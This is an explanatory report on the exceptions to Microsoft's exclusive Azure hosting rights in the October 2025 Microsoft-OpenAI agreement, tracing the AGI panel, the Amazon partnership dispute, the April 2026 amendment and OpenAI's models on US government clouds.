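# OpenAI's exceptions to Microsoft's exclusive rights in the October 2025 agreement

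## What Microsoft's exclusive rights covered and what the October 2025 agreement changed

Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new definitive agreement on 28 October 2025. It required OpenAI to keep its API, the interface through which customers' software reaches its models, on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, with three exceptions. First, OpenAI could develop some products with other companies and run those that were not APIs on any cloud. Second, it could give US national-security customers API access on any cloud. Third, it could release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met certain capability criteria. *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) announced an amendment on 27 April 2026 that ended this exclusivity by letting OpenAI serve all its products on any cloud.

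The exceptions permitted things that Microsoft's exclusive rights would otherwise forbid, and what they permitted depends on where a model runs. When a customer uses a model through an API, the model stays on the host's servers. A bank's software, for example, sends a question over the internet and gets text back, but the bank never holds the model, so a contract can name one cloud as the only host. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters (the numbers fixed by training). Anyone with enough hardware can then download the model and run it anywhere, so no cloud can be its only host.

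### Buying, serving and licensing

A cloud provider can hold exclusive rights over three different things in a deal like this one:

- the purchase of computing capacity, where the AI company agrees to rent the processors that train and run its models from one provider only
- the serving of models, where customers' requests go to one provider's data centres, whoever sells the access
- the licence to the underlying intellectual property (IP), where one partner alone may build the models and their code into its own products.

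One of these rights can be exclusive while another is not. In September 2020, news came out that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful language model. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had left its board, complained publicly that Microsoft had captured the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to him in a text message that later became a court exhibit. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) reproduces the message. Altman wrote that Microsoft had a copy of GPT-3 for its own products but that OpenAI could still offer API access to everyone, and OpenAI did go on serving the model to its own customers.

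In November 2025, six days after closing the deal with Microsoft, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion infrastructure contract with Amazon Web Services, GeekWire reported. OpenAI was buying capacity from Microsoft's main cloud rival while its API stayed on Azure. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft affirmed the exclusive licence and Azure's exclusive hosting of "stateless" APIs (those that keep no memory between calls), and separately affirmed OpenAI's freedom to commit to computing capacity elsewhere (OpenAI, 2026).

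### From the 2019 contract to the September 2025 memorandum

OpenAI first used Amazon's cloud. According to an internal Microsoft slide deck that GeekWire found among court filings, Amazon was supplying $50 million of computing for $10 million in committed funds, and the contract came up for renewal in September 2016. Microsoft won the business, and that November Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Azure would be OpenAI's primary cloud.

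In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option for a second billion, and received exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) dates Azure's exclusive status to 2023. Neowin's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise historic partnership* agrees with GeekWire on 2019, which looks like the better date because GeekWire worked from the filings. Microsoft invested up to $2 billion more in March 2021 and a further $10 billion in January 2023, when the companies extended the partnership.

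The 2019 deal also gave Microsoft a say in how OpenAI could organise itself, which became important in 2025. Certain "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, needed approval from investors who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block a restructuring even though it had no seat on OpenAI's board.

In January 2025, the companies loosened the first of the exclusive rights by replacing the clause that made Microsoft OpenAI's only cloud provider with a right of first refusal. When OpenAI wanted new computing capacity, it had to offer the business to Microsoft first and could buy elsewhere if Microsoft declined. The terms for the API did not change, as SiliconANGLE noted, so customers' requests to OpenAI's models still had to run on Azure even where another company had supplied capacity for training.

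On 11 September 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding, with 45 days to settle final terms. They closed the transaction on 28 October.

### The October bargain

OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure. It had announced in December 2024 that it would unwind its "capped-profit" structure, which limited investors' returns, and it wanted to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing that change by the end of 2025. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered the change, so Microsoft could hold up both the restructuring and the funding. The negotiation took nearly a year, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Gives Microsoft 27% Stake, Completes For-Profit Shift* (2025).

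Much of the argument was over the price of Microsoft's stake. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, valued OpenAI at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. The companies set Microsoft's share at 32.5% in the memorandum, and new investors' money then diluted it to about 27%. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025), the companies' joint summary of the deal, put the value of that holding at about $135 billion, which implies about $500 billion for the whole company. California Insider reported trial evidence that Microsoft's board had earlier expected a target return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, and that this target would rise over time until OpenAI had paid it.

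Microsoft also received rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after artificial general intelligence (AGI). The rights excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware. OpenAI committed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over computing capacity and accepted the three exceptions.

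Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in exchange for $250 billion of business from OpenAI. The right had not obliged OpenAI to buy anything, so its value depended on what OpenAI later wanted. Whether this was a good trade depends partly on how quickly OpenAI must spend the money, and the companies did not publish a timeframe. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators, reports $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI for the year to June 2026, including revenue-sharing payments. At that rate, $250 billion would take more than ten years. Revenue from OpenAI then rose to $10 billion in the quarter ending in September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, according to Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026). The exclusivity had ended before that quarter began, so losing the exclusive right to host the API had not, at least by then, reduced what Microsoft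 earned from OpenAI.

OpenAI gained its new corporate form, the funding that depended on it, and a free choice of suppliers. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, later wrote that the company had relied on a single compute provider three years earlier, and that working with several gave it resilience and certainty of supply. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) interpreted the deal as favouring Microsoft. That seems right for the licence and the stake, but OpenAI got most of what it could have wanted on computing capacity. It signed a contract with Amazon six days later, which suggests it had been waiting to use its freedom to choose suppliers.

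### The AGI panel and how long exclusivity would last

Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft kept its exclusive IP rights and exclusive hosting of the API "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". The agreement set no calendar date for the end of API exclusivity, and how long both arrangements lasted depended on who could decide that AGI had arrived.

Under the earlier terms, OpenAI decided whether AGI had been reached. A declaration by its board would have cut Microsoft off from future models, according to GeekWire. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a broader effect, in which Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void. On either account, OpenAI had a large financial interest in the decision. GeekWire's narrower version fits better with OpenAI's July 2019 announcement, quoted by Willison,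 which spoke of licensing some of the company's "pre-AGI technologies".

The test itself was also loose. The 2019 contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as The Verge reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), and people could argue for years over whether a system met that description. The companies seem to have wanted something firmer by 2023. Willison cites a report by The Information, a technology publication, that under that year's agreement AGI would be achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That threshold is easier to measure, but meeting it would be little evidence that a machine can do most human work.

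In October 2025 the companies added a check. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. Verification would then have had several effects:

- OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would have stopped.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would have ended, unless they had already run out in 2030.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would have continued through 2032.

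On the most natural reading, the exclusive rights, like the first two effects, end only once the panel verifies AGI. The companies wrote only that exclusivity would last "until" AGI and did not say that the panel had to verify it first. But it would be odd if OpenAI needed the panel's agreement to stop sharing revenue but not to take its API to another cloud.

The panel removed Microsoft's risk that OpenAI would end the exclusivity by its own decision. It also made the exceptions more valuable to OpenAI, because they were the only way to put an API or a jointly built product on another cloud while the general rule stood, which might be a long time. It is hard to say how long, because the joint summary does not cover who would choose the panel's members, what standard they would apply or how quickly they would have to rule. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft affirmed that the contractual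 definition of AGI was unchanged but did not state it, so it remains unclear whether the 2019 wording, the reported profit test or some other formula applied. They also did not publish an end date for API exclusivity that would apply if AGI never came. The 2032 date applied to Microsoft's IP rights, and nothing in the summary extends it to hosting.

None of this was tested. Under the April 2026 amendment, the remaining payments run to 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. Willison takes that wording to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

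### What the public record contains

The main public text of the October 2025 agreement is the joint summary, a blog post with eleven bullet points on what changed, while the 2019 contract is 36 pages long. The summary describes the government exception and the open-weight exception in one sentence each.

Securities filings add figures but little about the terms. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2025), submitted the day after the announcement, includes the blog post as an exhibit but not the contract. Microsoft reported the post under the heading for information that a company shares with all investors at once, not the one for entry into a material agreement. It also "furnished" the post rather than filing it, which spares a company some of the liability attached to formal filings. The accounting notes in Microsoft's annual report describe the agreement in one sentence, as extending the partnership,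 and then cover Microsoft's holding in OpenAI (by then about 25%) and its revenue from OpenAI.

Court records give more detail, but mostly about earlier years. Musk sued OpenAI and Altman for abandoning the company's nonprofit mission, with Microsoft as a further defendant, and the case went to a jury trial in April 2026. The 2019 contract and many of the emails and messages behind the history above became public as trial exhibits. The information on the approval rights and the rival valuations also comes from the filings. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the documents, called the latest batch a partial record that Musk's side had selected to support his claims.

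Much therefore depends on the wording of the summary, which is not always clear even where the companies defined a term. Lockwood, in notes on the deal, could not tell whether Microsoft kept rights to both "research IP" and everything else, on different terms. It probably did, with rights to research methods lasting until 2030 or verified AGI, and rights to model architecture, weights and code lasting through 2032. But the companies listed models meant only for internal use as research IP while excluding model weights from that category. A model is hardly usable without its weights, so it is unclear which period covered a model that OpenAI had built but never released.

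## Products made with other companies and the rule that APIs stay on Azure

The first exception in the October 2025 agreement covered products that OpenAI made with other companies. OpenAI and Microsoft described it publicly in three short sentences, which amount to this:

- OpenAI could jointly develop "some products" with third parties.
- If a joint product was an API product, only Azure could host it.
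- If it was not an API product, any cloud could host it.

The companies did not define "API product", although the whole rule depended on it. They also did not explain which products "some" left out.

ChatGPT is easy to classify. People type into a finished application and never connect software of their own to the model, so it is not an API product and OpenAI could host it away from Azure. (ChatGPT is OpenAI's own product, not a joint one, so the clause may not have been written with it in mind. But Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later confirmed that OpenAI could run it anywhere.)

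A travel company's booking app that sends customers' questions to an OpenAI model is also an easy case, but with the opposite result. Because the app uses the API, the rule required the model to run on Azure. The app could run on Amazon's cloud or anywhere else, because the rule restricted only where OpenAI's API ran.

An agent platform is much harder to classify. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps, such as reading a complaint, looking up the order and issuing a refund. A company that buys an agent platform sets up its agents and gives them work, but may never send a request to a model itself. In that respect the platform resembles ChatGPT. But the platform sends many requests on the company's behalf, and these resemble the travel app's. The platform could run on any cloud if the test was what the customer bought, but all those requests belonged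 on Azure if the test was how the product reached the model.

### How a stateful service uses a stateless model

The companies came to argue about this in terms of "stateless" and "stateful" services. A language model keeps nothing between requests. Even a chatbot that seems to remember a conversation must reprocess all of it for each new question, as Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft considering suing OpenAI over Altman's recent deal with Amazon, report claims* explains. With a stateless API, developers store the history themselves, choose what the model needs to see and resend it with each request.

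A stateful runtime is a hosted service that does this work for them. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) lists what such a service carries forward: memory and history, the state of tools and workflows, and the agent's identity and permissions. The refund agent might work like this:

1. A complaint arrives, and the runtime stores it.
2. The runtime sends the model the complaint together with the agent's instructions.
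3. The model returns a request to look up the order.
4. The runtime checks that the agent has permission, does the lookup and stores the result.
5. The runtime sends the model everything so far, now with the order details, and the cycle repeats until the refund is done.

The runtime holds all of the memory. The model starts from nothing at step 5, as it did at step 2, so a stateful service still depends on a series of stateless requests. It is less clear whether these requests count as "API calls". A provider that hosts both the runtime and the model can pass requests between them internally, without offering any customer an API to the model. The computation would be the same as if it did offer one, but a contract could treat the two arrangements differently.

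### How Altman and Nadella read the clause

The October summary does not use the word "stateless", but Altman and Nadella used it three days later, on 31 October 2025, in *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella*, an episode of the investor Brad Gerstner's podcast BG2. Gerstner suggested that OpenAI could not put its leading models on another big cloud until 2032, unless the panel verified AGI sooner, but could distribute agents and several other products elsewhere. Altman replied that OpenAI would keep "stateless APIs on Azure exclusively through 2030" and distribute everything else in other places. He credited the phrase to Nadella.

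Altman said "stateless API" where the summary said only "API", which would leave a stateful API free to run on Amazon's cloud. He also replaced "until AGI" with 2030, a date the summary attached only to Microsoft's rights to research methods. He may have mixed up the two rights, or the contract may have contained a 2030 limit that the companies left out of their summary. Such a limit is compatible with "until AGI" if exclusivity was to end in 2030 or at AGI, whichever came first. Altman presumably knew the contract, so his remark is some evidence for the limit, but it was a quick answer on a podcast and nothing else published at the time supports it.

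Later in the episode Nadella explained why the stateless API was worth so much to Microsoft. He said a business building an application wants to combine the API with computing, storage and a database to hold the state. Microsoft sells all of those, so hosting the API exclusively brought customers to the rest of Azure, including some who might otherwise have stayed with Amazon. A stateful runtime on Amazon's cloud would threaten that business, because Amazon would supply the storage and other services around the model.

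Nadella took a stricter line in a November interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. Dwarkesh Patel asked whether ChatGPT still counted as stateless if it stored information between sessions. Nadella said OpenAI had two businesses: ChatGPT, finished software that could run anywhere, and the API, a developer platform that was exclusive to Azure. The analyst Dylan Patel, who was also interviewing him, asked about a stateful product that OpenAI built with a partner. Nadella said that even this would have to come to Azure. Dylan Patel then asked about a case where OpenAI and the software company Salesforce trained a model together and deployed it on Amazon's cloud without using an API. Nadella gave the same answer and mentioned only a few exceptions, such as the US government.

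This is hard to square with the summary, which allowed joint products on any cloud if they were not API products. It seems more likely that Nadella misspoke or understood "some products" very narrowly than that he assumed almost any joint product would need the API, since the Salesforce example ruled that out. Within weeks of signing, the two chief executives were therefore describing different boundaries. According to Altman, everything except the stateless API could move to other clouds, while Nadella's account kept nearly everything built with a partner on Azure.

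### The Amazon deal

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, which tested the rule that APIs stay on Azure. Amazon would invest $15 billion in OpenAI at the start and another $35 billion once certain conditions were met (*OpenAI and Amazon announce strategic partnership*, 2026). According to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, Amazon would not owe the remaining $35 billion if the cloud partnership ended, so OpenAI could lose that money if it had no right to sell through Amazon.

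Under the partnership, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI would build a stateful runtime for agents and offer it on Bedrock, AWS's service for using AI models. AWS would also become the exclusive third-party cloud distributor of Frontier, a platform OpenAI had launched earlier that month for companies to build and manage teams of agents. OpenAI would add $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with AWS, and use about two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. The two companies would also develop customised models for Amazon's consumer applications, which is close to the Salesforce example that Nadella had said would need Azure.

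In a joint statement the same day, Microsoft and OpenAI said that their agreements had "always contemplated" collaborations like the one with Amazon and that the October terms had not changed. They said Azure's exclusive hosting of stateless APIs covered any stateless calls to OpenAI's models that resulted from work with a third party, "including Amazon". OpenAI's own products, including Frontier, would continue to run on Azure. Microsoft would also receive a share of OpenAI's revenue from partnerships with other clouds, so it stood to earn money from the Amazon deal wherever the models ran.

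The two announcements did not make clear where the models behind the Amazon products would run. InfoQ (2026) reported that customers who bought Frontier through AWS would run inference (the computing that produces a model's answers) on Bedrock, while those who bought it from OpenAI would use Azure. A VentureBeat article corrected on 9 March reported that the entire application would run on AWS for Amazon's customers. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with the joint statement. In Network World's *OpenAI's $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test* (2026), Scott Bickley of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group suggested that Frontier might instead only coordinate agents and send its model calls to Azure. Microsoft would then be paid for the usage.

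Bickley's version would have satisfied Microsoft, but it is probably not what Amazon and OpenAI intended. OpenAI wrote that the Trainium capacity would support demand for the runtime and Frontier. Chips in Amazon's data centres would be of limited use to those products if Azure did all the inference. OpenAI also described the runtime as running "natively in Amazon Bedrock".

### The threatened lawsuit

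On 18 March 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against Amazon and OpenAI. Reuters relayed the claims in *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026). An earlier version of the story, by Tanna (2026), noted that Reuters could not immediately verify them. Microsoft executives reportedly thought the plan was not feasible and would violate the spirit of the agreement, if not the letter. A person described as familiar with Microsoft's position said, "We will sue them if they breach it."

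In a milder public comment, a Microsoft spokesperson repeated the joint statement's sentence about stateless APIs and said the company was confident that OpenAI understood the importance of this "legal obligation".

Microsoft argued, according to TechSpot's summary, that nobody could realistically build an enterprise system of this size without stateless calls underneath. That is right as a description of how agents work. OpenAI reportedly answered that it was not giving Amazon's customers a back door to the stateless models, and that it had the right to make new products with third parties as long as they did not cross a "red line". Turner's *Microsoft, Amazon Clash Over OpenAI Cloud Rights* defines crossing that line as being primarily offered as an API. Under that test, what happens inside the product does not matter. The word "primarily" would also allow a product to include an API as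 long as the API was not the main thing on sale.

Each side could cite a document the companies had published jointly. The October summary restricted API *products*, which supports OpenAI, since a customer who buys an agent platform is buying more than access to a model. The February statement covered stateless API *calls* that result from a collaboration, which supports Microsoft, since the runtime has to make such calls or very similar requests. OpenAI could reply that a request passed internally between Amazon's servers is not an API call. But then the sentence about collaborations would have covered very little, and Microsoft presumably had a reason for wanting it included.

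Amazon seems to have seen the risk. According to Tom's Hardware's account of the Financial Times report, the company told staff to prefer phrases such as "powered by" and not to say that the runtime "enables access" to ChatGPT or "calls on" it. This suggests that Amazon's lawyers expected the argument to be about whether Amazon was selling access to a model. It does not show that Amazon thought it was breaking the agreement, because lawyers often control wording when a case is arguable either way.

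The companies were already in talks to settle the matter before Frontier launched on AWS. A court case could have derailed OpenAI's plans to go public, as Turner pointed out, and Microsoft had an interest in those plans because it owned about 27% of OpenAI. Bickley expected the companies to negotiate a settlement. After they settled, BTW Media found no public court filing or ruling, and no report of a suit had appeared before they changed their agreement.

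### The April 2026 amendment

Microsoft and OpenAI ended the dispute on 27 April 2026 by removing the restriction that had caused it. The main changes were these:

| Subject | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | API only on Azure until AGI, with exceptions | All products on any cloud, but first on Azure |
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive until AGI, with rights to models and products through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
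| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Share of revenue until the panel verified AGI | Same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Share of revenue | None |

The hosting term gave OpenAI what it had wanted from the Amazon deal and more. It no longer had to show that a product was stateful, jointly developed or something other than an API before putting it on another cloud. Microsoft remained the "primary cloud partner" and kept the right to have products launch first on Azure, unless it "cannot and chooses not to" support the capabilities they need. The literal wording requires both conditions to hold before OpenAI can skip Azure, so OpenAI would apparently still have to wait if Microsoft could support a product but chose not to. That would be strange, and the companies may have meant "or". OpenAI also did not mention a minimum period between a launch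 on Azure and one elsewhere, so Microsoft's head start might be months or only hours.

The change to the licence mattered less for hosting, but it let OpenAI license its technology to others, including Microsoft's competitors.

Under the payment terms, verified AGI would no longer cut off Microsoft's income from OpenAI, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI gained a cap on the total it would pay. The companies did not publish the cap or the percentage of revenue OpenAI pays. The IPKat (2026), a blog on intellectual property law, cites leaked reports of a figure of around 20%. At that rate OpenAI would pay $20 billion on every $100 billion of sales, so it could reach a low cap well before 2030 but might never reach a high one.

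OpenAI probably gained more overall, because Microsoft gave up an exclusive right that had no published end date. But that right had become less secure. To enforce it, Microsoft would have had to sue a company in which it held a large stake, over terms that the two companies' chief executives had explained differently, and it might have lost. In exchange for giving up the right, Microsoft got more certain payments, and as a shareholder it would also benefit if OpenAI sold more through Amazon.

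### OpenAI's models on Amazon's and Google's clouds

OpenAI used its new freedom the next day, 28 April. *OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents come to AWS* (2026) announced a limited preview on Bedrock of OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.5, then its best, and its coding agent, Codex. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) described this as the first time AWS customers could use OpenAI's frontier models through Bedrock. Even OpenAI's reading of the October clause had reserved this kind of ordinary API access to models for Azure. OpenAI and AWS probably began preparing the preview while the talks with Microsoft were still going on, since they could hardly have done it in a day.

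The preview also included Bedrock Managed Agents, which AWS and OpenAI developed jointly. It keeps context and carries out multi-step tasks, much like the stateful runtime they had promised in February, though OpenAI did not use that name at the launch. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)*, the managed runtime handles both inference and memory, and agents run entirely inside AWS. If this was the product planned in February, Microsoft was right to suspect that the model calls would not go to Azure.

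AWS later moved the models and Codex out of preview. According to AWS's *OpenAI models and Codex on Amazon Bedrock are now generally available*, customers need no separate subscription and pay per token, the small unit of text by which providers measure a model's use. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* that neither company has published how much extra business this brought.

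Google followed on 21 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that its models and Codex would join Model Garden, Google Cloud's catalogue of AI models. This put them on all three major US clouds. *OpenAI Brings Frontier Models and Codex to Google Cloud's Model Garden* (2026) reported that customers would be able to pay with money they had already committed to spend with Google. The first release was limited to invited customers, who could use three models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) for development and internal testing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026) noted that these customers could not yet build live services on it. The companies planned general availability "in the coming weeks".

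Google was now offering customers a direct competitor to its own Gemini models in the same catalogue. Mike Leone, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Fried that this would not necessarily hurt Google much, because customers would still pay it for the cloud platform, data services and security around whichever model they chose. Nadella had described the value of the Azure-only API similarly a year earlier.

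## API access for US national-security customers on any cloud

Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI could "provide API access to US government national security customers, regardless of the cloud provider". A military planner's software could therefore send requests to an OpenAI model in Amazon's data centres, whether or not the service was stateful and regardless of who had developed it. The exception for jointly developed products, by contrast, still kept the API on Azure. No other customers had a similar exception for ordinary API access to OpenAI's proprietary models, so it mattered who counted as a national-security customer, but the companies did not publicly define the term.

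### Who counted as a national-security customer

The exception covered only the US government, so the Pentagon and the CIA clearly qualified and allied governments almost certainly did not. Britain's Ministry of Defence, for example, would have had to use Azure, unless perhaps an American agency bought the access and shared it.

Civilian agencies are harder to classify. The Department of Energy maintains nuclear weapons, and the Treasury contains both an intelligence office and the tax service. A test based on the customer's identity might have included or excluded the whole Treasury, while one based on the customer's activity could have let the intelligence office use Amazon's cloud and kept the tax service on Azure. Federal information-security law already defines a "national security system" by its use, for example in intelligence work, commanding forces or handling classified information.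 That definition would have given a sensible answer, but the companies did not refer to it in their summary.

It is similarly unclear whether the exception covered contractors, but it probably covered their work for national-security agencies and not their own business. Read literally, it excluded them, because a company that builds software for the Pentagon is not part of the government. But contractors write and run a lot of the government's software, so excluding them would have made the exception awkward to use. Classified clouds also normally serve contractors. Microsoft (2025) described the services in its Top Secret cloud as open to government agencies and their authorised partners in defence and intelligence.

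### Why the choice of cloud mattered

An agency cannot send secret documents to an ordinary commercial API. The model has to run in an environment that the government has assessed and approved for that kind of data. The main levels are:

- **FedRAMP High**, the strictest of the Low, Moderate and High levels in the federal programme for assessing cloud services. It is for unclassified data whose loss or exposure could do severe harm, such as law-enforcement records.
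- **Impact Levels 4 and 5 (IL4 and IL5)**, from the Defense Department's own scale. IL4 covers "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not classified. IL5 covers more sensitive information of that type, as well as unclassified national security systems.
- **Secret and Top Secret regions**, groups of data centres that a provider keeps apart from the public internet and runs for classified work. Secret data corresponds to IL6 on the Defense Department's scale.

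An agency that already keeps its data in one provider's approved environment has a strong reason to want the model there too. Otherwise it must move the data or connect two clouds, and both require more security work.

Azure had reached all of these levels before October 2025. In August 2024, Microsoft announced that its Azure OpenAI service, including GPT-4o, had FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 approval (Microsoft, 2024). Authorisation followed for its Top Secret cloud in January 2025 and its Secret cloud in February. By April, Microsoft could therefore offer OpenAI's models at every level of government classification (Microsoft, 2025). It later announced that it had added GPT-5.2 to both classified clouds.

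Agencies could already use OpenAI's models for secret work. The exception offered a way to do so to agencies whose data was with Amazon or another provider. OpenAI's rival Anthropic was already serving some of them. When Amazon opened Bedrock in one of its Secret regions in November 2025, the launch models were a government version of Anthropic's Claude and two of Amazon's own, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025).

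The exception affected fewer agencies than AWS's position as the world's largest cloud provider might suggest, because the federal government was still "heavily contracted with Microsoft", as Washington Technology's *OpenAI announces availability across cloud providers* (2026) reported.

### The Pentagon agreement and the Amazon contract

OpenAI's first large Pentagon deployment of 2026 probably did not need the exception, because ChatGPT was already allowed to run on any cloud. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (9 February 2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, a platform that serves 3 million civilian and military staff.

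On 27 February, the day it announced its partnership with Amazon, OpenAI agreed to deploy its models in the classified systems of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Anthropic had just lost its place there because it refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* (Sriram, 2026), Anthropic had been supplying Claude to classified military and intelligence systems through AWS and the software company Palantir. Its departure therefore left a gap on Amazon's cloud.

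OpenAI could not yet fill it. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, citing The New York Times, noted that OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government used. When OpenAI published its terms, it committed to a cloud deployment but did not name a provider. Azure could have hosted the models, so the Pentagon agreement did not depend on the exception either.

The exception became important in March, when OpenAI signed a contract to sell access to its models through AWS to US defence and government agencies, for classified and unclassified work. OpenAI confirmed the deal on 17 March, and Sriram connected it to the freedom OpenAI had gained in October. The direct revenue was probably small. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Teams With AWS to Strengthen Government Partnerships*, one of The Information's sources expected the Pentagon deal to bring in only millions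 of dollars over 15 months, while OpenAI projected $30 billion for the whole year. OpenAI may have cared more about corporate customers, who often take government work as a sign that a supplier can be trusted.

"Government agencies" is a broader category than "national security customers", and AWS had reportedly agreed to sell to other parts of the government as well. OpenAI could have kept some of those sales within the October terms by offering ChatGPT or, by its own interpretation of the terms, a stateful service for agents. AWS might also have been able to resell API access to models running on Azure, though the February 2026 joint statement named only Microsoft and OpenAI as sellers of the stateless APIs. But no exception seems to have allowed ordinary API access on Amazon's cloud for an agency such as the Department of Education.

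Nobody had to settle this question. The Financial Times reported a legal threat a day after the AWS contract became public, but the threat concerned OpenAI's commercial agent platform, not its government sales. The April 2026 amendment then let OpenAI serve any customer on any cloud. OpenAI had signed a contract that relied on the exception, but there seems to be no public record of an agency using its API on a cloud other than Microsoft's before the amendment. Agencies do not always announce classified deployments, so one may have existed.

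### OpenAI's models in AWS GovCloud

AWS GovCloud is a pair of US regions that Amazon keeps separate from its ordinary cloud for sensitive but unclassified work. On 3 June 2026, AWS (2026) announced that GPT-5.4 was generally available in the western region. Approval at FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5, which also covered OpenAI's open-weight models, came on 25 June, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Between those dates, an agency that needed the approval could see the model in the catalogue but would not normally have been able to use it for protected data.

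Amazon offered the service to regulated industries as well as to government. A bank or hospital would hardly qualify as a national-security customer, so the October exception would not have covered a general launch like this, which depended on the April amendment.

AWS made GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, two models from a newer family, available in both GovCloud regions on 24 August, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Microsoft added both models and the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to Azure's government cloud on 9 September, according to Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026). Amazon therefore offered Terra and Luna in its government regions 16 days before Microsoft did, even though the amendment said that OpenAI's products would launch first on Azure. The companies may apply that rule only to a product's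 first commercial launch, in which case it does not cover government regions.

By December 2026 the position on the two clouds was as follows:

| Level | OpenAI's proprietary models on Azure | OpenAI's proprietary models on AWS |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 | Approved by August 2024 | Approved June 2026 |
| Secret | Authorised February 2025 | In the March 2026 contract, no launch announced |
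| Top Secret | Authorised January 2025 | In the March 2026 contract, no launch announced |

The entries for classified work on AWS are partly inference. News reports said the contract covered classified work but did not specify the levels. Amazon already runs Bedrock in Secret and Top Secret regions, so OpenAI's models would not need a new service there, but each model still needs government approval.

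OpenAI also sells to agencies directly, but its own API and its ChatGPT service for government have reached only FedRAMP Moderate. The API and Codex in GovCloud have FedRAMP High and IL5, according to OpenAI's compliance table. Agencies that need the API at the higher levels therefore still have to get it through another company's cloud. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* (2026) reported that ChatGPT Mil, the version on GenAI.mil, has its own IL5 accreditation.

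### Who controls the safeguards

A company that serves its own model can refuse a customer, filter requests and watch for misuse. When AWS serves OpenAI's model, AWS runs the servers and deals with the customer, so OpenAI has to keep control through its contract with AWS or through software that runs alongside the model.

OpenAI can limit what agencies get by deciding which models it supplies. But OpenAI and AWS have not published their contract, including any terms on who has the final say over which models are offered or whether AWS must notify OpenAI before a sensitive agency gets access. Some access terms are public for GPT-5.6 Cyber, a cybersecurity model that Amazon added to GovCloud in November 2026. Customers must enrol and obtain approval to use it, but they do not have to share data with OpenAI, according to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds GPT-5.6 Cyber access in AWS GovCloud (US)*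 (2026). For this model, the main control is over who gets access, and OpenAI may see little of what customers do with it.

The published terms for the Pentagon are more detailed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out these points on hosting and control:

- The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a computer aboard a drone.
- OpenAI runs the "safety stack", the filters and other protections around the model, and can update its classifiers (programs that detect forbidden uses).
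- OpenAI does not have to supply models without safety training.
- OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay involved.
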